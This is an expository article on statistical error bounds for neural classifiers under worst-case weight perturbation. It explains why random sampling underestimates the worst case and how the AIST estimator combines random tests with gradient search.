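# Statistical error bounds for neural classifiers under worst-case weight perturbation, and why random sampling underestimates the worst case

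## Weight perturbations, the errors they cause and how a test can bound them

A neural classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed number of classes. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the classifier gets most of a collection of labelled examples right. Developers then freeze the weights, measure the error rate on examples that were not used in training, and put the classifier to use. The measured rate applies only to those exact weights, and if they change afterwards, the error rate may be higher. A statistical error bound under weight perturbation is an upper limit on this new error rate, including on inputs that nobody has tried. It holds with a stated confidence for a stated kind of weight change.

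A network with weights w assigns the class f(x; w) to the input x. A weight perturbation is a list of changes u, one entry per weight, and the changed network computes f(x; w + u). Weights can change for several reasons. Engineers round them to fit them into fewer bits, which *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives as one practical reason to study the subject. Memory cells can also fail. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) describes chips that run their memory at reduced voltage to save energy, where the rate of bit errors grows exponentially as the voltage drops. Analog chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a small device, and *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) lists circuit noise,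 manufacturing variation and drift among the causes of changes in conductance. Weights can also be changed on purpose. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, 2025) considers an attacker who flips a tiny number of bits in the memory that holds them.

### The perturbation set

No guarantee can hold against every change to the weights, because unrestricted changes can make the network compute any function its architecture can represent. A guarantee therefore applies only to a specified perturbation set, which contains all the allowed changes. Both the shape and the size of this set affect the guarantee.

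AIST's *Technical Report on Machine Learning Quality Evaluation and Improvement* (2024), from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, uses a box scaled to the weights:

|uᵢ| ≤ α|wᵢ| for every weight i.

The perturbation ratio α is the largest allowed change in a weight divided by the size of that weight. With α = 0.01, a weight of 0.5 may move by 0.005 either way, a weight of 0.02 may move by 0.0002, and a weight of zero cannot move. All weights may reach their limits at once, so the allowed perturbations form a box. Tsai and colleagues also use a box, but theirs has the same absolute width for every weight in a layer, so a small weight can change sign. This cannot happen in the relative box when α is below 1.

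A Euclidean ball instead limits the total movement, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes, to at most a radius ρ. In a network with 10,000 weights and ρ = 1, a single weight may move by up to 1 if the others don't change, but if all the weights move equally, each may move by only 0.01. Jacobson and colleagues use a ball to describe sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose close neighbours also have low loss.

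For digital memory, it is more natural to measure a perturbation by the number of flipped bits. The deliberate attack in Stutz and colleagues may flip at most ε bits in the whole stored network, and at most one in any single weight. The set of allowed perturbations is finite and very different from a small box around w. In an 8-bit unsigned integer, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1 step and flipping the highest changes it by 128, so a single flip can be negligible or can move the weight across half its range, however small the weight was. This fits their finding that bit errors do much more damage than rounding errors. A guarantee for one set of perturbations carries over to another only if the first set contains the second.

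An average also requires probabilities for the changes. AIST draws each uᵢ uniformly from its interval in the box. The random-error model of Stutz and colleagues flips every bit with the same probability p. Jacobson and colleagues use Gaussian noise centred on zero. They justify this for analog hardware by arguing that a constant shift of the weights can cancel any known offset, and that the sums each layer computes are Gaussian even if the individual device errors are not. The last two models have no hard limit, because every pattern of flips and every size of Gaussian noise has some probability. A worst case therefore makes sense only after one chooses where to cut off the tail.

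### Three errors and their order

Whether a perturbation does harm depends on the input too. Let D be the distribution that produces labelled inputs, that is, pairs of an input x and its correct class y. Let the loss ℓ(x, y, u) be 1 if f(x; w + u) differs from y, and 0 if they agree. Three error rates follow, and they differ in where one averages and where one takes the maximum:

- The average perturbed error draws both the input and the perturbation at random. In symbols, A = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Eᵤ ℓ(x, y, u), where E stands for the expected value.
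- The error of the single worst perturbed network picks one perturbation from the set, the most harmful one overall, and applies it to all inputs: S = maxᵤ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ℓ(x, y, u).
- The worst-case perturbed error picks the perturbation separately for each input: W = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ maxᵤ ℓ(x, y, u). It is the expected share of inputs that at least one allowed perturbation misclassifies.

As long as the random draws stay inside the set, A ≤ S ≤ W. The first inequality holds because the order of the two averages can be swapped, which makes A the mean error rate of all the perturbed networks, and a mean cannot exceed the maximum, S. The second holds because, on each input, the loss under any one perturbation u is at most the largest loss that any perturbation achieves there, so the error rate under u is at most W. This is true of every u, including the worst one, whose error rate is S. All these sets include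 u = 0, which gives the original network, so its ordinary error cannot exceed S or W. It can exceed A, since random changes sometimes correct a mistake.

A small example separates all three. Suppose there are three equally common inputs and three equally likely perturbations:

| | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | wrong | right | right |
| Input 2 | wrong | right | right |
| Input 3 | right | wrong | right |
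| Error of that network | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Three of the nine cells are wrong, so the average perturbed error is 1/3. The worst single network, the one with u₁, has an error of 2/3. But each input is misclassified under at least one perturbation, so the worst-case perturbed error is 1. The gap can be far larger. With a thousand inputs and a thousand perturbations, if each perturbation causes an error on exactly one input, different for each perturbation, then A and S are both 0.1% while W is 100%.

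Which error matters depends on how the weights change in practice. A manufacturer who ships many analog chips can read A as the mean error rate across the fleet, but the rate for any one chip, whose pattern of faults is fixed, may be as high as S. An attacker who writes to the memory only once can cause an error rate of at most S. If the attacker can change the weights between inputs, only W is a safe limit. If W is 2%, the classifier gives the right answer on 98% of inputs under every change in the set.

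Papers differ in whether they use W or S, so it is easy to compare numbers that measure different things. Tsai and colleagues take the worst perturbation for each data sample, which corresponds to W. The sharpness-aware minimisation objective that Jacobson and colleagues give has one perturbation for the whole data set, which corresponds to S. The attack of Stutz and colleagues also corresponds to S, because it looks for one set of bit flips that raises the loss over a whole batch of examples.

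### Bounds from held-out examples

All three errors are averages over D, which is unknown, so a tester must work from a finite sample. Suppose the tester draws n labelled examples independently from D, with the weights already final, and the classifier gets k of them wrong. As the proof of this kind of bound in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows, the tester can treat the results as independent coin flips only if the classifier was fixed without looking at the test examples. Each result is then wrong with probability p, the true error, and k follows the binomial distribution.

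Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, reverses this reasoning by discarding every value of p under which k or fewer errors would have had a probability below δ. The largest value left is the upper bound. Its confidence is 1 − δ, meaning that if many testers each drew their own sample and computed their own bound, at most a share δ of the bounds would fall below the true error. People often misread this as a 1 − δ chance that the true error lies below the bound a particular tester got.

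The exact binomial limit needs a computer, so simpler formulas are common. Hoeffding's inequality gives

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 1.7 percentage points, whatever k is. This makes the bound looser than necessary for a classifier that makes few errors, because the count of a rare event varies less from sample to sample than the count of a common one.

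The inverse-kl bound makes use of this fact. It measures how far an observed rate q lies from a candidate true rate p by the binary Kullback-Leibler divergence,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and defines kl⁻¹(q, b) as the largest p, from q upwards, for which kl(q‖p) is at most b. Setting q = k/n and b = ln(1/δ)/n gives an upper bound on the true error with confidence 1 − δ. There seems to be no simple formula for kl⁻¹, but *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) recommends Newton's method, which finds the number easily.

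For 50 errors in 5,000 examples, an observed rate of 1%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 2.7% and the inverse-kl bound gives 1.4%. For no errors, the limits are 1.7% and 0.06%. Hoeffding's bound follows from the inverse-kl bound by replacing kl(q‖p) with 2(p − q)², which is never larger (Pinsker's inequality). This replacement loosens the limit considerably near zero error, where the inverse-kl limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n and Hoeffding's only in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the limit there takes twice as many examples with the inverse-kl bound and four times as many with Hoeffding's. The choice of formula matters less in the middle of the range. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 trials, the square-root formula gives a true error between 0.26 and 0.50, and the exact binomial calculation gives one between 0.30 and 0.47, both with 90% confidence.

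A tester often wants several statements to hold at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. So if each of N statements fails with probability at most δ/N, all N hold with confidence 1 − δ. The statements need not be independent. Requiring all N to hold loosens the bounds only slightly, because δ enters the formulas through a logarithm and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(N/δ).

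The same formula works for any definition of "wrong" that is a yes-or-no property of each example. To bound the average perturbed error, a tester can pair each test example with a fresh random perturbation and apply the formula to the number of misclassifications. To bound the worst-case perturbed error, the tester instead counts an example as wrong if at least one allowed perturbation causes the classifier to misclassify it. The second bound is harder to obtain only because the tester must establish, for each example, whether such a perturbation exists in a set with thousands or millions of dimensions.

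### When no draw fails

The obvious way to look for a harmful perturbation is to try some at random. For one labelled input, let the individual error r be the probability that a random perturbation makes the classifier misclassify it. If a tester draws m perturbations independently and none causes a mistake, how large can r still be?

If the individual error is r, a single draw does no harm with probability 1 − r, and m draws in a row do no harm with probability (1 − r)ᵐ. Values of r for which this probability falls below δ are out. Solving (1 − r)ᵐ = δ gives the limit

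r ≤ 1 − δ^(1/m), with confidence 1 − δ.

For large m, this limit is close to ln(1/δ)/m, or about 3/m at 95% confidence. After 100 harmless draws, the upper limit on the individual error is 2.95%, and after 1,000 it is 0.30%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 harmless draws.

The union bound extends this statement from one input to all the thousands in a test set. For 5,000 inputs, a limit of 1% and a total failure probability of 5%, AIST calculates that 1,215 draws are needed, about four times as many as for one input. (Its formula uses δ/(2n) where the argument above would use δ/n, which makes it slightly more cautious.) Since the union bound does not require independence, the same 1,215 perturbed networks can be used for every input, but the test still requires about six million classifications.

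The limit never reaches zero, however large m is. A run without failures shows that harmful perturbations are rare for this input but not whether any exist, and the worst-case perturbed error depends on whether they do. For this reason the AIST estimator, which combines random draws with a gradient search, counts an input as risky only if its individual error exceeds a small tolerance threshold θ.

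### Why not use the training data?

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025) point out in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* that held-out examples cannot be used for learning, which is a drawback when data are scarce. Langford notes that for some problems, training on those examples as well would reduce the true error from 50% to zero. A bound computed from the training data would avoid this problem, because no examples would have to be held out.

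The formulas above don't apply to the training error, because they require a classifier fixed before the examples are drawn. The weights were chosen in training because they did well on those examples. The usual fix is to prove a bound that holds simultaneously for every classifier training could have produced. The simplest PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds divide δ among a list of candidate classifiers using the union bound, which adds the logarithm of the list's length to ln(1/δ). Rademacher bounds add a penalty for how well the candidates' losses can match random plus and minus signs on the training sample. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a random network from a distribution that may be chosen in training, with a penalty for how far that distribution is from one fixed before seeing the data.

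For neural networks, the penalty is often so large that the bound is vacuous, meaning correct but uninformative. Take a network with 100,000 weights of 8 bits each. It has 2^800,000 possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 554,500. With 60,000 training examples and all settings treated equally, the b in the inverse-kl bound comes to 9.2. The upper limit on the network's true error is then 99.99%, even if it makes no mistakes in training. Rademacher bounds can be vacuous too. If the candidates are flexible enough to produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, their complexity is 1/2, and the bound adds twice that, so the limit is 100% or more. More data does not always help, since Tsai and colleagues cite experiments in which some bounds of this kind got worse as the training set grew.

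Tsai and colleagues report non-vacuous training-data bounds in the setting they study, and AIST lists methods that get such bounds below 100% by compressing the network, adding randomly labelled data to training, or working with distributions over functions instead of weights. AIST judges that lowering these bounds remains difficult in practice. They are useful for designing training methods because they show which quantities a method should keep small. For estimating the error rate of a finished network, testing it on a few thousand fresh examples usually works better.

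### Where the inputs come from

Every bound so far assumes that the test examples are independent draws from D and that the inputs in use also come from D. Langford calls the independence of the draws the "only unverifiable assumption" in his theory. He gives the example of weather prediction, where days far apart are close to independent but successive days are not. Ignoring this dependence can make a bound much too low. Suppose 5,000 test images are frames from 50 video recordings, and the classifier gets either all the frames of a recording right or all of them wrong. If it makes no mistakes, the formula with n = 5,000 gives a limit of 0.06%. But the test contains only 50 independent draws, so the correct limit is 5.8%.

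A shift in the inputs causes a different problem. Suppose 2% of the test distribution consists of night-time images, and the classifier gets half of them wrong but makes no other mistakes. Its true error rate is 1%, and a good test will bound it at a little over that. If the classifier is then used where 40% of the images are taken at night, its error rate rises to 20%. The bound still holds for the test distribution, and a larger test set or a higher confidence level would not have helped, because both concern only the error rate on that distribution. If no kind of input has become more than c times as common as it was in the test distribution, c times the old bound is still a valid limit. In this example, c is 20. The test gives no limit for inputs that never occurred under the test distribution. AIST treats detecting such changes during operation as a separate task with its own methods.

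A bound on the average perturbed error also depends on the distribution of the perturbations. Stutz and colleagues show measurements from one memory chip whose faulty cells line up in columns, whereas their random-error model would scatter them evenly, so an average over scattered errors need not hold for that chip. The worst-case perturbed error doesn't depend on how likely each perturbation is, so a bound on it applies as long as the real weight changes stay inside the set and the inputs come from D.

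## Why random samples miss the worst perturbation: a calculation

If many random perturbations all prove harmless, harmful ones are probably rare, but the worst one could still do a lot of damage. A short calculation shows that when perturbations are small enough for the network to respond almost linearly, the worst one can be hundreds of times as harmful as a typical random one in a network with about 120,000 weights.

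### A linear model of the margin

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. For one input, let M(u) be the margin under the weight perturbation u, and let gᵢ be the derivative of the margin with respect to weight i at u = 0. For small perturbations,

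M(u) ≈ M(0) + Σ gᵢuᵢ.

In the relative box that AIST uses, weight i can move by at most α|wᵢ| either way. The largest margin change it can cause alone is therefore aᵢ = α|wᵢgᵢ|. The most harmful perturbation moves every weight to its limit in whichever direction lowers the margin, and the losses add up to

L = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d,

where d is the number of weights. If L exceeds M(0), the box contains an adversarial perturbation, meaning an allowed perturbation that causes a misclassification.

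A random draw moves each weight by a random share of its limit. Weight i then changes the margin by aᵢtᵢ, where tᵢ is uniform between −1 and 1. This change has mean zero and variance aᵢ²/3. The weights move independently, so their variances add, and the total change has the standard deviation

σ = √(Σ aᵢ² / 3).

In a random draw, most of the gains and losses cancel. In the worst perturbation nothing cancels, because every weight pushes the margin down. The ratio of the two is

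L/σ = √3 · Σaᵢ / √(Σaᵢ²) ≤ √(3d).

The upper limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the ratio reaches it when all the aᵢ are equal. AIST's test networks have 121,930 perturbed weights and biases (a bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum). If they all affected the margin equally, the worst loss of margin would be about 605 standard deviations.

Random draws practically never land that far out, or even half as far. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to sums of independent bounded terms like this one, and it limits the probability that a random draw costs at least a share c of the worst loss:

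P(loss ≥ cL) ≤ exp(−c²L² / (2Σaᵢ²)), which is exp(−c²d/2) for equal aᵢ.

With 1,000 equal weights and c = 1/2, the limit is e^−125, or about 5 × 10^−55. If an input's margin is half of L, the worst perturbation has twice the effect needed to misclassify it, but no feasible number of random draws would find an error.

### The best of many draws

A tester who draws N random perturbations looks at the most harmful one. When many weights have similar influence, the change in margin is close to Gaussian, and the expected largest loss of margin among the N draws is roughly σ√(2 ln N). For uniform draws, it is never more than this. The bound grows very slowly with N, rising only from 3.7σ for a thousand draws to 5.3σ for a million.

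| Number of equal weights | Worst loss in standard deviations | Expected best of 1,000 draws, at most | Expected best of 1,000,000 draws, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 68% of worst | 96% of worst |
| 32 | 9.8 | 38% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 55 | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| 121,930 | 605 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

L and σ both grow in proportion to α, so the same numbers show how far a random test can overestimate the safe range. If adversarial perturbations of an input first appear at some perturbation ratio, then with 121,930 equal weights, the 1,215 draws of AIST's test would typically find none until the ratio was about 160 times as large.

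A uniform draw moves a weight by only half its limit on average. A tester can make the perturbations larger by sending every weight to a randomly chosen end of its range, which samples only the corners of the box. Each weight then changes the margin by exactly aᵢ, up or down, with variance aᵢ² instead of aᵢ²/3. This multiplies σ by √3, but the worst loss is still 349 standard deviations away.

Sampling corners helps so little because the directions of the changes matter much more than their sizes. With 1,000 equal weights, a corner causes at least half the worst loss only if at least 750 of them move in the harmful direction. The chance of drawing such a corner is the same as the chance of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Hoeffding's bound of e^−125 still applies, because it depends only on the range of each term.

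### What the sample does guarantee

Random draws remain the right tool for estimating the average perturbed error. Their mean is an unbiased estimate for a network of any size, and its precision depends on the number of draws, not the number of weights. For one input, 1,215 draws estimate the individual error with a standard error of at most 1.4 percentage points. The largest loss in the sample, however, can never exceed the true maximum, and in high dimension more draws hardly reduce the underestimate.

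Control engineers have a general theory of such sampled guarantees, called the scenario approach. They want the best design that meets a requirement for every value of some uncertain quantity. Because there are infinitely many values, they sample N of them and find the best design that meets the requirement for those. According to *Distributed Algorithms for Robust Convex Optimization via the Scenario Approach* (2016), this design meets "most, albeit not all" of the possible requirements. More exactly, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that the design violates the requirement for a new random value is at most ε.

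The search for a maximum fits this scheme. Let t be the smallest number such that no perturbation reduces the margin by more than t. With N sampled perturbations, the estimate of t is the largest reduction among them. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) gives a condition on the sample size. If the engineer chooses k quantities, the probability of fewer than k successes in N trials, each with success probability ε, must be at most δ. Here t is the only quantity to choose, so k = 1 and the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ. The previous section derived the same limit from a run of harmless draws.

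Nuclear safety analysis uses a special case called the Wilks limit. An analyst runs 59 random trials and takes the largest result. The analyst can then be 95% confident that at most 5% of all trials would exceed it, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. In the linear model with 121,930 equal weights, the largest margin loss in 59 draws would be at most about 2.9σ on average. It would be a correct limit for 95% of random perturbations, but the worst perturbation would reduce the margin by more than 200 times as much.

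The condition does not depend on the number of weights. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a required sample size that grows linearly with the number of quantities the engineer chooses, whatever the dimension of the uncertain quantity. The guarantee therefore takes relatively few samples for a finished network, but using it to choose the weights themselves would take far more. In an example from *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (2020), 15 variables and a violation probability of 0.1% already require more than 200,000 samples. The theory also assumes convexity, and neural network training is not convex.

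Descriptions of the method can suggest more than it proves. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) says that a solution which survives enough random samples is "statistically likely to be robust to the entire uncertainty set". That is true only if one measures the set by probability and ignores a remainder of size ε. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) illustrates this remainder with an example in the plane. A point must lie inside a circle, which is the same as lying on the inner side of every tangent. The sampled version checks five random tangents, and its solution satisfies all five but lies outside the circle, on the wrong side of 20% of all tangents.

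A tester could try to extrapolate from the sample to the worst case. The draws give an estimate of σ, and in the linear model L is at most √(3d) times σ, so an input would be safe if its margin exceeded 605 times the standard deviation of the observed margin changes. Many safe inputs would fail this test, and passing it would not prove an input safe if the margin were not linear across the box. The tester could instead fit a curve to the tail of the sampled errors, but this can also underestimate the worst case. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried it on simulated optical hardware in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, and in two of four tasks the fitted tail ended below an error that a search had reached.

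### Searching along the gradient

In the linear model, nobody needs luck to find the worst perturbation. The signs of the derivatives gᵢ give the harmful direction for every weight, and backpropagation, the method that training uses to compute gradients, finds all of them in a single backward pass through the network. Gradient-based search uses this information repeatedly. For one labelled input and the relative box, it works as follows:

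1. Choose a loss that rises as the margin falls, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The count of errors itself is no use here, because it is flat almost everywhere and its gradient is zero.
2. Start at u = 0 or at a random point in the box.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at w + u.
4. Move every weight by a fixed fraction of its limit α|wᵢ|, upwards if its derivative is positive and downwards if it is negative.
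5. Project the result back onto the perturbation set. For a box this means resetting any uᵢ that has passed its limit to that limit.
6. Classify the input with the weights w + u. If the answer is wrong, stop and record u. Otherwise go back to step 3, until the allotted number of steps runs out.
7. Restart from a new random point.

Step 4 uses only the sign of each derivative because every weight in a box has its own limit. Even a weight with little influence should move to its limit, since this doesn't restrict the others. Other perturbation sets need different steps, and *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives the best step for a family of sets. In a Euclidean ball, where one limit applies to all the weights together, the best step follows the gradient itself. If only n weights may change, all within the same absolute limits, the best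 choice is the n weights with the largest derivatives.

When the margin is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere, and one full-sized step lands on the worst corner. If all the weights in AIST's network mattered equally, a test with 1,215 random draws would reach less than 1% of the loss at that corner. In a real network the gradient changes as the weights move, so the search takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Sun and colleagues prove that one step is still nearly optimal if the loss is convex and smooth near w and the set is small enough. For a box, their error term grows with the width of the box multiplied by the number of weights, so in a large network the result covers only very narrow boxes. A neural network's loss also may not be convex in the weights.

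### Success is proof, failure is not

A successful search produces a specific perturbation. Anyone can check that it lies in the set, add it to the weights, and confirm that the network misclassifies the input. This proof doesn't depend on how the search found the perturbation, on the linear model, or on any statistical assumption.

By contrast, a failed search does not guarantee that there are no adversarial perturbations, as AIST notes. A made-up example with a single weight shows how a search can miss one. Let s be the weight's change as a fraction of its limit, from −1 to 1, and let the margin be 0.3 + 0.2s − 0.6s³. Near s = 0, the margin shrinks as s decreases, so a search with small steps lowers s and settles near s = −1/3, where the margin is still 0.26 and there is no error. At s = 1, however, the margin is −0.1 and the classifier is wrong.

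Random restarts can fix this failure, because any start to the right of s = 1/3 leads to the error and a uniform random start lands there one time in three. Plain random sampling would also work, since about 3% of draws hit the region where the margin is negative. Neither remedy is reliable in a space with a hundred thousand dimensions, because the search may settle in many different places and nobody knows how many restarts would be enough.

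Flat regions are another obstacle. Sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the weights along the gradient during training, and Jacobson and colleagues found that vanishing gradients hamper it when the perturbations are large. A search in a wide box may have the same problem, since a gradient near zero barely indicates which way to move. A coding error or a badly chosen step size can also make a search fail, and the network then looks robust.

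Searching for adversarial perturbations across a whole test set therefore also gives only a lower bound on the error. If a search finds them for 300 of 5,000 test inputs, the worst-case perturbed error on the test set is at least 6%, but it could be as high as 100%. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every allowed perturbation.

### The gap in real networks

Most of the theory on this gap concerns changes to the input, but the mathematics is the same for weights. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed a clear distinction between robustness to random noise and to adversarial perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated the size of the gap for changes measured by Euclidean length. If the boundary between two classes is flat enough, random noise must be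 about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change before it causes an error, where d is the number of input values. For the large images in their tests, √d is about 400.

They also studied an intermediate case, in which an attacker picks the worst change within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then drops to √(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change 10 times as long as the shortest one, so a search keeps much of its advantage even when it is limited to a small part of the space. In tests on four combinations of network and data set, the lengths they measured for this 1% case were on average 4% to 10% above the prediction. The theorem behind the prediction requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least roughly 500 times the distance from the input to the boundary in this case, and the requirement is far stricter for a single random direction.

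A ball looks the same from every direction, so its factor of √d does not depend on how the classifier's sensitivity is spread across coordinates, but the factor for a box does. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that for uniform noise in a box the factor is, up to constants, the sum of the absolute sensitivities divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This is the ratio L/σ from above without the √3. For a linear classifier with a randomly chosen direction, the factor is about 0.8√d. If the aᵢ in AIST's network had this kind of spread, the worst loss would be about 483 standard deviations instead of 605.

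Sun and colleagues directly perturbed the weights of ResNet-34, an image classifier with about 22 million weights. They let every weight change by the same absolute amount ε and compared a random corner of the resulting box with the corner found with one gradient step. They used each perturbation for the whole data set, so the results measure the error of a single perturbed network, not the worst case for each input. The unperturbed network classified 72.5% of the ImageNet images correctly.

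| Change in every weight | Accuracy, random corner | Accuracy, one gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | within 0.1 points of 72.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.001 | within 0.1 points of 72.5% | 22.2% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |

Testing only random corners would have revealed no problem at 0.001, where a single gradient step destroyed most of the accuracy. But the gap is smaller than the linear model allows. Random corners needed a box perhaps 10 to 100 times as wide to do similar damage, while √d for this network is over 4,000. In AIST's experiments with handwritten digits, too, the search began to find errors at about a tenth of the perturbation ratio that random draws needed, while the linear model would give a factor of 160 for 121,930 equal weights.

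One likely reason is that some weights affect the loss more than others. Suppose 100 of the 121,930 weights account for half of L and the rest share the other half equally. The worst loss is then only 35 standard deviations. If a single weight accounts for half of L, the worst loss is 3.5 standard deviations, and a modest number of draws will include one where this weight is near its harmful limit, which alone produces about half the worst loss. Sun and colleagues found uneven sensitivity in ResNet-34, where the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, are the most vulnerable part.

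Dominant weights narrow the gap between random samples and the worst case only if every random sample changes them. Sun and colleagues allowed 100 of ResNet-34's weights to change, by 1 each. Changing the 100 weights selected using the gradient reduced accuracy to 0.1%, while changing 100 randomly chosen weights left it practically unchanged, since a random choice would almost never include the weights that matter.

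Curvature also reduces the gap. Suppose the loss has no linear part and rises with the square of each weight's movement, by b·tᵢ² for weight i. Moving a weight in either direction then raises the loss, so the effects of different weights no longer cancel. The largest possible increase is bd. A uniform draw produces a third of that on average, and every corner produces all of it, however many weights there are. A trained network can come close to this case because training pushes the gradient of the average loss towards zero.

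The same effect may appear in Sun and colleagues' test of a language model. They drew 10,000 random perturbations of fixed Euclidean length, and 99.5% of them changed the loss by less than 0.00007. A gradient step of the same length changed it by about 0.044, roughly 600 times as much. But the linear theory had predicted a limit of 0.000025 for the random draws, so the measured limit was nearly three times what a purely linear loss would allow.

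The gap is modest when there are few parameters, as the first rows of the table for equal weights show. The optical simulation of Roy and colleagues has 32 adjustable parameters, and their search found errors up to about three times the worst of 200 random devices. The gap depends on how many quantities vary independently, which can be much smaller than the number of weights. If a change in temperature scales all the weights in a layer by the same factor, a network with four layers has only four random quantities, and a thousand random draws will usually come close to the worst combination.

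## How the AIST estimator combines random tests with gradient search

Random sampling misses rare harmful perturbations, and a gradient-based search that finds none doesn't prove that none exist. Yoshinao Isobe, a researcher at AIST, therefore combined the two in an estimator whose upper bound also covers unseen inputs. He introduced it in *Estimating Generalization Error Bounds for Worst Weight-Perturbed Neural Classifiers* (2024), and Chapter 7 of AIST's technical report describes the method. AIST's free program *WP-GEB-Estimator-2* (2024) implements it.

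The estimator perturbs weights instead of inputs, partly because this works for any kind of input. A small change is easy to define for an image but, as AIST points out, not for a city name in a table.

### Which inputs count as risky

In symbols, the individual error of a labelled input (x, y) is

r(x, y) = Eᵤ ℓ(x, y, u),

with u drawn uniformly from the relative box. The generalisation risk is the probability that a new input from the distribution D is risky, meaning that its individual error exceeds the tolerance threshold θ:

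G(θ) = P(r(x, y) > θ), with (x, y) drawn from D.

The average perturbed error A is the mean of the individual errors over D, and G(θ) is the share of those same errors that lies above a threshold.

The 2024 technical report calls G(θ) the "worst weight-perturbed generalization error", while the page for version 2 of the program calls it the "generalization risk". The newer name is less misleading because G(θ) equals the worst-case perturbed error W only when θ is zero. At θ = 0, a single harmful perturbation is enough to make an input risky, because a network's scores change continuously with its weights. If one perturbation causes an error, all perturbations close enough to it do too (ignoring exact ties), so the harmful perturbations have a positive probability. As θ rises, fewer inputs count as risky and G(θ) falls below W.

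Three made-up classifiers show how far apart the numbers can be:

| Individual errors | A | G(1%) | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% for every input | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% for one input in 50, zero for the rest | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| 100% for one input in 50, zero for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The classifier in the top row has no generalisation risk at θ = 1%, but an attacker who can choose the perturbation for each input can make it misclassify every input. In the middle row, the vulnerable inputs barely affect the average but count fully towards the risk.

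A limit on the risk G(θ) also limits the average error A. Risky inputs have an individual error of at most 1 and all others at most θ, so A ≤ G(θ) + θ. A limit on the average gives a much weaker limit on the risk, since Markov's inequality gives only G(θ) ≤ A/θ. At θ = 1%, an average of 0.5% still allows a risk of up to 50%.

### From the sampled perturbations to the whole box

The tester has n labelled examples that played no part in training, and draws m perturbations uniformly from the box. For each example, let r̂ be the share of the m perturbed networks that get it wrong. The inverse-kl bound turns this observed share into an upper limit on the individual error:

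r̄ = kl⁻¹(r̂, ln(2n/δ₀)/m).

Here δ₀ is the part of the total failure probability δ that the tester allots to sampling perturbations. Each limit fails with probability at most δ₀/n, so by the union bound all n limits hold at once with confidence 1 − δ₀.

The tester then counts an example as risky if its limit r̄ exceeds θ. If all the limits hold, this count includes every example whose true individual error is above θ, and possibly some whose true individual error is lower. Let q̄ be the share of the test set that the tester counts as risky. With confidence 1 − δ₀, q̄ is at least the true share of risky examples in the test set.

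### From the test examples to unseen inputs

Whether an example's individual error exceeds a fixed θ doesn't depend on which perturbations the tester happened to draw. The n test examples therefore behave like n independent coin flips, each of which comes up risky with probability G(θ). A second use of the inverse-kl bound gives

G(θ) ≤ kl⁻¹(q̄, ln(2/(δ − δ₀))/n).

Strictly, the bound should use the true share of risky test examples instead of q̄, but the tester doesn't know that share. Using the larger q̄ can only loosen the bound, because kl⁻¹ rises with its first argument. Sampling perturbations fails with probability at most δ₀ and sampling inputs fails with probability at most δ − δ₀, so the final bound holds with confidence 1 − δ.

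AIST uses n = 5,000, δ = 0.1 and δ₀ = 0.05. If 100 of the 5,000 examples (2%) count as risky, the generalisation risk is at most 2.6% with 90% confidence. If none do, the risk is at most 0.07%. Only a larger test set can narrow the gap between the observed share and the bound. More perturbations let the tester use a lower θ, but their number doesn't appear in this last formula.

### The bound on the average perturbed error

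The same classifications also give an upper bound on the average perturbed error. Let Â be the share of errors among all n × m classifications. AIST first extends it from the sampled perturbations to all perturbations,

Ā = kl⁻¹(Â, ln(2/δ₀)/m),

and then from the test examples to all inputs:

A ≤ kl⁻¹(Ā, ln(2√n/(δ − δ₀))/n).

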